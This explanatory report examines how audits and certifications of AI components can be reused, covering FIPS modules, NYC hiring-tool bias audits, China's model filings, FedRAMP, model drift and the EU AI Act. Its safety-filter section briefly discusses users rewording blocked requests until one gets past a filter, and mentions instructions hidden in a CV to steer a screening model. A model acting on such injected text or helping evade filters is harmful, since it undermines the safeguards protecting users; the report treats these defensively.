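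The rule on changes is much stricter than the EU's one-third threshold for fine-tuned models. The acceptance letter no longer applies after any change to the component. A product maker that changes the component without the developer's help must show that the changed version meets the objectives.

### Car parts and FDA master files

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a safety element without a particular car in mind. The supplier makes assumptions about the car, called assumptions of use, and the carmaker has to check that they are true. For example, a supplier might develop a brake sensor on the assumption that the car will detect a lost signal within a tenth of a second. A carmaker whose software takes a second can't rely on the supplier's safety evidence without further work, even if the sensor is perfect. A supplier of AI driving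 software would need similar assumptions about things like camera positions, the car's speed, and the weather.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses master files to protect trade secrets. A supplier gives the regulator confidential information about something it makes, and many applicants can cite the file without seeing it. An AI model's maker could in principle file details of its training data similarly, and each company that builds on the model could cite them.

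A master file would let the model maker avoid disclosing its secrets to 200 customers. But it would help only where a regulator examines the finished product and has the staff to read the file, and no regulator examines the screening tool before it goes on sale. The screening firm also couldn't see the file, and it needs to know the model's weaknesses to design around them. A master file could therefore supplement the information the firm receives but not replace it.

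### Validated encryption modules

The United States and Canada jointly validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data in a larger product. Independent laboratories test each module against a standard called FIPS 140, and the two governments' programme reviews the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports over 1,000 active modules. A US federal agency that requires encryption must use a validated module, and the programme treats data encrypted in any other way as unencrypted.

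More of the approval carries over here than in the aviation scheme, because the product maker does not repeat the module's tests. The maker has to show that the product uses the validated version and that the module does all of the product's encryption. NIST's *Validated Modules* advises agencies to ask for a signed letter saying so, with the certificate number, and to compare it with the public entry. Using an approved encryption method in the product's own code is not enough. The validation doesn't cover the supplier's reliability or ownership. It also doesn't cover the rest of the product, so the bank's chat could encrypt every message with a validated module and still show one customer's balance to another.

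Each certificate has a public status that tells agencies where they can use the module.

| Status | In a new system | In an existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | No | Yes, if the agency accepts the risk |
| Revoked | No | No |

A module normally stays active for five years, or two if its validation is interim. It can also become historical because the standard has changed. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the older version, FIPS 140-2, to become historical after 21 September 2026. Agencies could then no longer choose those modules for new systems, even though the modules would be no weaker than before.

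If a validated module A uses functions from another validated module B, A becomes historical on B's expiry date, even if A's own five years are not over. Under the same rule for AI, a certificate for the bank's chat could not remain fully current after the filter's certificate expired.

A historical status would also be useful for filters whose certificates lapse because the tests are out of date. If the bank had to stop using such a filter that day, its customer chat might run without one until the bank found a replacement. With a historical status, the bank could keep using the filter while it tested another, and new buyers would know not to adopt the old one.

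### Qualifying the tools that check other software

Companies also use software to test software, and a faulty test tool can let a faulty product through. Makers of cars and aircraft therefore have to qualify some of their tools, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. How strictly a checking tool must be assessed depends on whether its errors would be caught later. For example, a program that searches code for mistakes needs less scrutiny if engineers will also check that code by another method.

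A tool's qualification does not always carry over in full. Under the FAA's guidance, a developer that used qualified tools on a reusable component must give the product maker the plans, requirements and summary for each tool. The product maker may have to complete part of the qualification, because some tests depend on the computer in the aircraft.

The same principle applies to automated graders, models that mark another model's answers. Suppose the screening tool writes a short explanation for each ranking, and the screening firm uses a grader to find explanations that hold an applicant's age against them. Of 10,000 explanations, 100 have this fault, and the grader flags 80 of those with no false positives. The 20 it misses may do little damage if a recruiter trained to spot the fault reads all 10,000 anyway, but nobody will see them if people read only the flagged explanations.

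Checking a sample of the rest may not reveal the grader's mistakes. If someone reads 500 of the 9,920 unflagged explanations, chosen at random, the chance of finding none of the 20 faulty ones is about 36%, and the firm could easily conclude that its grader misses nothing. Before relying on the grader alone, the firm should test it on a large set of explanations that people have already marked, with enough faulty ones to measure how many it misses.

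A laboratory can use a safety filter as a checking tool and have a person review its decisions before anyone relies on them, but the same filter acts immediately in a bank's customer chat. If it blocks a harmless message, the customer may complain and the bank may learn of the error. Nobody is likely to complain about a harmful message that gets through, so the filter should be tested more strictly for misses.

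The bank might argue that the language model is a later check, because it refuses many harmful requests by itself. Suppose the filter misses 2% of harmful requests and the model answers 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. If the wordings that get past the filter also get past the model, 2% get past both and the second check adds nothing. The bank has to test the two together to find out which case is closer to the truth.

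### Assumptions of use for a safety filter

The hypothetical certificate for the model maker's filter lists what the laboratory tested, but it would also need to list what the bank must do for those results to hold. The draft below follows the FAA's practice of pairing each assumption with work the product maker must do.

| Assumption | What the bank must show |
|---|---|
| The chat uses version 3.2 at a threshold of 0.80 | Its records show the version and threshold for every decision |
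| The filter receives all the text that the model receives | It blocks a harmful request at the end of a very long message or inside an attached document |
| Nothing alters the text after the filter has checked it | No later step translates, shortens or adds to the message |
| The chat holds a message if the filter doesn't answer | With the filter switched off, no message reaches the model |
| Users are adults writing in English | The chat sends other users and languages to a service that suits them |
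| A user can't keep rewording a blocked request | The chat stops or alerts someone after a set number of attempts |
| A customer can get past a wrong block | Someone reporting a stolen card reaches a person within a few minutes |
| The bank reports errors to the filter's maker | A named employee collects the errors and sends them |

The certificate should state how many attempts the laboratory allowed, because repeated attempts make it easier to get past a filter with a 98% success rate. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of getting through, a user who tried 20 wordings would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may do better than that.

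If one assumption fails, the bank can still use the results that don't depend on it. For example, if the bank opens the chat to Spanish speakers, it can no longer use the certificate's error rates for their messages, but a laboratory's finding that the filter can handle 1,000 messages a second may still hold. Linking each assumption to the results that depend on it, as the FAA does, lets the bank see what it has to test again.

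A supplier can also use assumptions to avoid responsibility. The assumption "Users will not try to deceive the filter" is useless, because stopping such users is part of the filter's job. "The bank will make sure the filter is suitable" is also useless, because it leaves the whole assessment to the bank. Each assumption should be something that the bank can check and has the power to make true.

### General-purpose models and narrow filters

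The older schemes work best for parts with fixed versions and narrow specifications. A general-purpose model often has neither, though the lack of a fixed version is the easier problem. A company that downloads a model can keep the same copy, and a company that hosts one could promise not to change a named version. The 2024 EU regulation required any product sold as certified to be strictly identical to the one evaluated. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* notes that a December 2025 amendment deals with product series and with keeping certificates current.

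A narrow specification is harder to supply for a language model than for a chip. The FAA expects a developer to describe every interface and analyse every setting. A chip's maker can do this because the chip accepts a limited set of commands. But a language model accepts any text, and its system prompt is in effect a setting with an unlimited number of values, so no laboratory could list which test results each possible prompt would affect.

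Unused functions are another difficulty. If a card's software never uses the chip's AES encryption, the card's laboratory can set that function aside. In aircraft, the product maker must ensure that nothing can switch on unused code by accident. The screening firm wants a model only to read job applications, but the model may also be able to write poems, give legal advice and find flaws in software. An applicant might trigger those abilities by hiding an instruction in a CV. The firm can make this less likely, but it can't reliably switch off everything it doesn't need.

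The older schemes are less tidy than this comparison suggests. The Joint Interpretation Library's 2018 guidance allows for cases where a card's maker uses a chip in an unforeseen way or ignores the chip's instructions. The card's laboratory can then consult the chip's laboratory, or ask for special samples on which to run its own test programs. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC 2022* (2025) notes that the method can in principle apply to any secure IT product with an independently evaluated component. The method evaluates security and does not assess whether a ranking is fair.

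The FAA's system of credits could be adapted to a general-purpose model if the assessor was willing to refuse credit often. A laboratory might give full credit for a test of whether a particular downloadable version reveals personal data from its training, as long as nobody fine-tunes that version. It might give partial credit for refusing harmful requests, with instructions for repeating the test after the product maker adds a system prompt. It would give no credit for fair treatment of job applicants. The screening firm would get less from such a certificate than a card maker gets from a chip's certificate, but it would know which tests were left to do.

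A narrow safety filter is more like the older components, although it still has to accept any text. Its maker can freeze the version, it does one task, and the bank may have only one setting to change. The bank can also run a set of the laboratory's test messages through its own installation and check that the scores match.

How closely a filter resembles an encryption module depends largely on what it blocks. The laboratory can define payment card numbers precisely and know the right answer for every test message, so the bank could reuse most of the results for a filter that blocks them, after checking that it was installed correctly. Whether a message encourages self-harm may depend on the rest of the conversation, and two careful reviewers may disagree. For a filter that blocks such messages, the bank would need tests on conversations like those its own customers have.

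## Can many organisations rely on one audit?

New York City lets several employers rely on one audit of a hiring tool. China has a lighter registration process for products that call a model already filed with the regulator. US federal agencies can reuse a security assessment of a cloud service. All three arrangements avoid repeated work, but they differ in how much later users still have to do.

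### What a New York bias audit measures

New York's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then its impact ratio:

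impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the screening tool advances 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The law does not require results by age or disability.

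US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

When a group is small, one person can noticeably change its ratio. In the department's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also leave this ratio out, because this group makes up less than 2% of the data.

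For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead an employer that interviews only the top scorers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and those are 70 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The median calculation fits an audit of the tool alone, although applicants experience the whole decision.

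### Audits built on other employers' data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning results from real use of the tool. These results may come from several employers, and the department's examples show when an employer may rely on them.

| Employer's position | What it may rely on |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | An audit of other employers' data, or of test data |
| Has used it for six months and has too few results | A pooled audit, if it contributes its six months of data, or an audit of test data |
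| Has used it for three years and has enough results | An audit of its own data, or a pooled audit to which it contributes; test data is not allowed |

The rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the pool. They also do not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A hospital could contribute its results for 40 nurses to a pool of 40,000 shop applicants and rely on the combined audit.

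A pooled ratio can hide a serious problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers each use the screening tool on 100 men and 100 women. At nine of them, it advances 50 of each. At the tenth, which uses a different job description, it advances 50 men and 20 women. Across all ten, the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.94. The tenth employer can publish that figure, although its own ratio is 0.40.

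The screening firm may arrange such an audit for all its customers, but the law makes each employer responsible for ensuring that one was done. The employer doesn't have to analyse its own results separately. An audit remains valid for a year even if the tool changes, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that a hosted language model's bias can change within that time.

### What employers published and what the city checked

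Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same tool and only one of them would need an audit, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

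Employers also have a reason not to publish poor results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. The published ratios are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports, all they could find up to early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and each audit had 20 independent ones, about 56% of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8.

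Missing information about applicants matters more. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 known women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women would be between 30% (45/150) and 63% (95/150), depending on how many of the 50 the tool selected. The impact ratio would be between 0.60 and 1.27, instead of the reported 0.90.

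Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

It was also hard to tell whose hiring the audits described. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. The law allows this, but a reader couldn't tell how much data from any one employer was in the figures. Worse than pooling data, one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

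New York City missed most of the potential problems in published audits of AI hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. All 32 companies were already known to have published audits, so the comparison provides little evidence about employers that published nothing.

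Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and carried out the audits with repeated results.

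Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new analytics division, and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor meets the law.

### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

Two sellers of hiring tools commissioned or took part in audits before New York required any. One of them, HireVue, sold software that scored recorded video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, the consultancy ORCAA examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

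ORCAA mostly interviewed people and read documents. It asked HireVue's staff, a customer, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software might fail them, then drew up a list of remedies with HireVue. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it had carried them out. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (ORCAA, 2020) concludes that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it also calls the work "not a comprehensive audit" and excludes assessments designed for individual customers.

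HireVue had been sending human reviewers the videos with too little content, about 5% of the total, and a disproportionate share of these were very short answers from minority candidates. After the audit, HireVue let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a reviewer. The report doesn't show whether those candidates did better when scored by the algorithm than by a person.

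In its announcement, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and described the audited use as "representative". ORCAA's report had said that this use was not necessarily common or representative, because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case. An article that Low (2021) reposted accused HireVue of misrepresenting the analysis. Brookings concluded from the early hiring audits that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

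In HireVue's defence, no law required the audit, and ORCAA gave the company credit for volunteering. HireVue had also started removing facial analysis from its models before the audit began. Customers would have found the audit's limits stated plainly in the full report but not in the announcement.

The audit of pymetrics was narrower and more technical. The company scored applicants with games, and said that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained any that failed. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a page by the auditing team, researchers at Northeastern University checked in summer 2020 whether the company's source code did this. They concluded that it did. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit and has four authors from the university and four from pymetrics. Joint authorship gives readers a reason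 to ask how independent the auditors were, though it doesn't show that they misread the code.

A model can pass that check and still treat a particular employer's applicants unequally, because the check takes place before they apply. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied what pymetrics' models later recommended at 156 employers, using data on more than 4 million applications (Fortune, 2026). In 10.62% of positions, the recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about 26% of applications from Black candidates went to those positions. Stanford HAI notes that the overall average hides these differences between jobs. New York's pooled audits have the same weakness.

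The study also found that people who applied to several positions screened by pymetrics were unusually likely to be rejected for all of them. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can normally try another, but that helps less if both use the same tool.

According to HireVue's summary of a second audit, the auditor, Landers, found no significant concern about adverse impact at the established pass marks, but recommended testing each assessment on the customer's own applicants once it was in use. HireVue said it had introduced this testing where technically feasible. Such a test would have revealed the problem at the tenth employer in the pooled example. The lawsuit against Workday, another seller of hiring software, may give vendors a further reason to offer such tests.

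### China's filed models and registered products

China's reuse rule concerns the model. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service is open to the public and could influence public opinion must have it assessed for security and file it with the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the list of filed services.

A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit is useful to product makers because, without it, a model that refused everything would do very well. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content.

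If a Chinese bank's chatbot directly calls a model already filed with the regulator, the bank can register the chatbot with the regulator's local office instead of completing a full filing. The bank must display the model's name and filing number in the product. At the end of 2024, the regulator counted 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 products that year. Both lists have since grown.

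The wording covers products that call a filed model directly, so a bank that had fine-tuned its own copy probably couldn't use the lighter route. That would be a sensible limit because fine-tuning easily weakens refusals, but it wouldn't apply to a bank that changes the model's answers with a system prompt. The bank remains responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, and the filing gives it some evidence about prohibited content but none about whether the chatbot quotes the right interest rate.

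### FedRAMP and the agency's own decision

HireVue had also told ORCAA that it had been through FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. ORCAA accepted this without checking because security was outside its expertise. A federal agency that wants to use such a service has to do more than accept the provider's statement.

An assessor, usually an independent firm, tests a cloud service's security controls, and the results go into a package of documents that federal agencies can read. Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, an agency must presume the package is adequate for its own decision, so it should not order the same tests again. It may add requirements if it can show a need for them.

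Each agency still issues its own authorisation to operate. A named official reads the package, considers what data the agency will put into the service and what would happen if it leaked, and accepts the remaining risk. The package also lists the controls that customers must run themselves, much like the customer controls in a SOC 2 report. Two agencies can read the same package and reasonably decide differently if, for example, one would store public timetables in the service and the other would store medical records.

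In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI services, mainly chat assistants for federal workers. The package that agencies can reuse still covers only security, not how often an assistant invents an answer. A separate White House memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to test high-impact uses of AI and assess their effects before starting them. It presumes that screening job applicants is high-impact. An agency that bought a tool for ranking applicants could therefore reuse its security package but would have to examine the rankings itself.

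### What the second user must do

| | New York bias audit | Chinese registration | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that is reused | Results of the tool, possibly from other employers | The model's filing | Security tests of the cloud service |
| What the second user does | Contributes its data if it has any, publishes the summary, notifies applicants | Registers the product and names the model | Reads the package, runs its own controls, decides whether to authorise |
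| Who answers for the remaining risk | The employer | The company offering the product | The agency, through the official who signs |

In all three, the second user stays responsible for its own use. The three differ in whether anyone must consider that use before it starts. FedRAMP requires an official to do so and to sign the decision. In New York, an employer can meet the audit requirement by posting a link to figures it has never compared with its own hiring.

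One advantage of China's rule over New York's is that users can see which model is inside the product. In 62% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job for which the tool was used. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed from one year's audit to the next.

New York could keep pooled audits and also show each employer its own ratio. The auditor already receives data from every employer that has used the tool, so reporting that employer's ratio beside the pooled one would take little extra work. This would help large employers most, because an employer with thousands of applicants could measure its own effect and has little reason to rely on an average. A small employer does need other companies' data, because a single applicant can noticeably change its ratio. If the tool advances ten of 20 men and eight of 20 women, the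 ratio is 0.8, and advancing one more or one fewer woman would change it to 0.9 or 0.7.

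## How long does an approval stay valid when the component changes?

A New York bias audit can stay valid after the tool changes. How much this matters depends on how much hosted models change in a year and whether their customers hear about the changes. Facchini investigated both questions by running the same audit three times over 13 months and reading what providers promise about changes.

### One audit, repeated a year later

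Each model in the study screened startups for an imaginary investment fund. It read a pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university changed. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six ethnic or national groups. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same three countries. This made 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per pitch.

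In September 2025, Facchini ran a first round of tests on one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Exactly a year later, the second round covered the one model still available in the same way, newer models from the same four providers, and one from Anthropic. In the third round, five weeks after that, six models judged six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls.

| Model first tested | What happened to it | Notice given | Notice promised in the documentation |
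|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 3.5 months | None for stable versions |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run by the hosting company Together AI | Withdrawn from the service used in the study on 14 May 2026 | Not found | 2 to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |

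Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering the default settings. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider retires the model or serves another under the same name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer's software can keep requesting the audited model and get answers from a different one.

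### A bias that persisted and changed size

Founders from the elite universities received more money on average in all 16 of the runs that used the original pitch. Facchini doesn't claim this is unfair. The advantage was large and appeared in every model, which made changes easier to measure.

GPT-4.1 had the same name in 2025 and 2026, and the requests sent to it were identical. Facchini measured the advantage using Cohen's d, which is the average difference in euros divided by the spread of the amounts. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small. The advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared. Together, the changes were too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test, which accounts for the study having only 36 names.

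The replacement for DeepSeek's model showed a larger change, and in a different measure. Among founders who got any money, the gap between elite and other graduates shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported a great improvement, but the gap in the share of founders who got funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33.

The published rates imply that the old model funded about 62% of elite graduates and 56% of the others, a ratio of 0.89. The new model funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. If the groups had been men and women applying for a job, the old model would have met the four-fifths guideline and the new model would have failed it.

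Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, although the evidence applies to only one model on one date, and suggests auditing the class. A class audit would help a buyer know which biases to look for, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a particular model is acceptable, because the advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 runs. It could also miss a fault that only one version has.

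Facchini developed the study's theory and three of its four hypotheses in their final form after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can show only that the data fit the theory. Facchini wrote the plan for the third round before its first call but amended it afterwards. The 2025 records don't show which model actually answered, so the cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown. The comparisons of old and new models from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral also span a year. Only OpenAI's old and new models answered on the same day, and the difference in their elite advantage could be due to chance.

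Facchini repeated each run only once, so the normal variation between runs is also unknown. The advantage for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. If Anthropic changed something, an audit could go out of date in five weeks. If the rise was ordinary variation, a single audit run might not have described the model reliably even on the day of the test. Either would make an annual audit less reliable, but the first would call for more frequent audits and the second for more repetitions in each audit.

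### What providers promise about changes

Facchini found no notice period as long as a year. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months for their generally available models, and Anthropic promises 60 days. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider gave half the promised time. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice.

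These promises are in documentation that providers can edit. The contracts Facchini read let providers change or discontinue their services, and none guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, though large customers may have negotiated better terms. One person coded the documents with help from a language model.

Retirement notices also don't cover changes to a model that stays on sale. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its computing setup a few times a year and that this can affect a model's answers, but the documents Facchini read don't give dates for them. The screening firm could therefore read every retirement notice and still miss a change that altered its rankings.

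### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under EU law, reassessment depends mainly on whether the system has changed. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if only its current user will keep using it. Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The European Union amended another part of Article 43 in July 2026 but did not change this rule.

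Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, which says a maker need not repeat tests on anything the modification doesn't affect. If the screening firm changes how its tool reads scanned documents, for example, it might still rely on its earlier tests on typed applications.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. If the screening tool adjusts its ranking weights each month to match recruiters' decisions, the firm could set a range for each weight, test the tool across those ranges, and let it learn within them. The exception would no longer apply if a weight moved outside its range.

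Replacing a model is not learning, so this exception doesn't fit it well. But the Act counts a change as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, so a properly planned replacement seems not to count either.

Some approvals also have a time limit. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and at most four for systems with a use listed in Annex III. The body can extend it only after a reassessment. Four years is long for a product built on a hosted model, because models can disappear sooner. Within 16 months of Facchini's first test, all four models will no longer be available on the services where the study used them.

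The screening firm has no such certificate, because it assesses its own tool. Article 44 sets no expiry date for the firm's declaration, so the firm has to reassess the tool only after a substantial modification. The firm also first decides whether a modification is substantial, though an authority can disagree later if it learns of the change.

### Changes to a retailer's hiring tool

Schnurr describes a case much like the screening firm's. A retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate them. The retailer would then become the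 provider and have to assess the modified system.

Schnurr then describes four smaller changes but does not say whether each is substantial. That depends mostly on what the vendor wrote and tested at the start.

In one variant, the retailer doesn't modify the software but uses it for every job it advertises. Ranking accountants is still recruitment, so the use stays within the same entry in Annex III, and Schnurr finds the law unclear on such expansions. The case for a new assessment seems fairly strong because the vendor's stated purpose was entry-level retail work. If the vendor had listed all jobs as the purpose, the retailer's use would not have been a change, but the vendor would have needed evidence for accountants as well as shop assistants.

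In another case, HR retrains the hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications. The type of data is the same, but the tool's results for different groups may change. If recruiters favoured men last year, the tool may learn to do the same. A vendor could plan for this by requiring HR to test each retrained version on a fixed set of past applications and reject any version that gives women an impact ratio below, say, 0.85.

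HR might also use settings the vendor supplied to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women passed at the old cut-off, so the ratio of women's to men's pass rates was 0.90. At the new one, 60 men and 45 women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.75 without any change to the code. The vendor presumably foresaw the change if it tested the whole range of the settings, but if it tested only the defaults, the retailer may have made a substantial modification.

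In the last variant, which matters most for shared components, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Overall accuracy can rise even as the tool gets worse for some applicants. Suppose a tenth of applicants are over 55 and the old model judged 80% of applicants correctly in every age group. If the new model is right about 89% of younger applicants and 71% of older ones, overall accuracy rises to 87%, but accuracy for the older group falls by nine percentage points. A vendor whose assessment covered only the old model would find it hard to call that a routine update.

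The same thing can happen when the vendor does nothing but the model maker starts serving a new model under the old name. The effect on applicants is identical, but the vendor may not know there is anything to assess. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for such changes, so the vendor would have to negotiate one in its written agreement with the model maker.

Schnurr also observes that a vendor can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more testing but allows for later changes. The danger is that a vendor describes many future changes but tests only a few. For a hiring tool, no outside assessor would challenge this before sale.

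A vendor can also avoid the rule through a series of small changes. Suppose it makes eight updates that it regards as routine, and each lowers the impact ratio for women by 0.02. The ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.79, though no single update looks substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether small updates have together become a substantial modification. A vendor can do this itself by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous one.

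Schnurr would otherwise leave routine updates outside the rule, because providers who fear a new assessment may put off improvements. This concern is reasonable, since a vendor that finds its tool unfair to older applicants should not have a legal reason to delay the repair. The exemption would also suit companies that update their products often, and the think tank's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series that included the paper. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which updates the rule covers.

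### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the FDA to approve some future changes along with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also covers when a change still needs a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

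Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to guide medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early real-world example. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and singled it out in a 2021 action plan for AI in medical software because its maker had used a plan for future modifications.

As a hypothetical example of the method, suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm states in its plan that it will retrain the alarm each year on new patients. The maker sets aside 20,000 past hospital stays that it will never use for training. It may release a new version only if, on those stays, the version catches at least 60% of sepsis cases and flags no more than 12% of other patients, at every hospital and in every age group. If a new version catches only 58% of cases among patients over 80, the maker can't release it under the plan, however well it does on average.

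The main advantage is that the regulator sees the limits before anyone knows whether the new version will meet them, so the maker can't choose limits to fit its results. The screening firm could write a similar plan under the AI Act, but the firm would approve its own plan. An employer could partly make up for this by asking for a dated copy of the plan before the first update.

A plan can't cover every effect of an update. In the hospital with four AI systems, the vendor of the risk-rating system followed its declared plan, and the update still delayed alarms from another vendor's system. Plans are also harder to write for products built on hosted models, because the product maker doesn't know what the next model will be like. The maker can still decide in advance which tests any replacement must pass.

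### "Similarly safe" models in the EU code of practice

Makers of the most capable models also want to reuse earlier evaluations when they release something new. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to have independent outside experts evaluate such models for systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for companies that have already shown that the model is comparably safe and for those that can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

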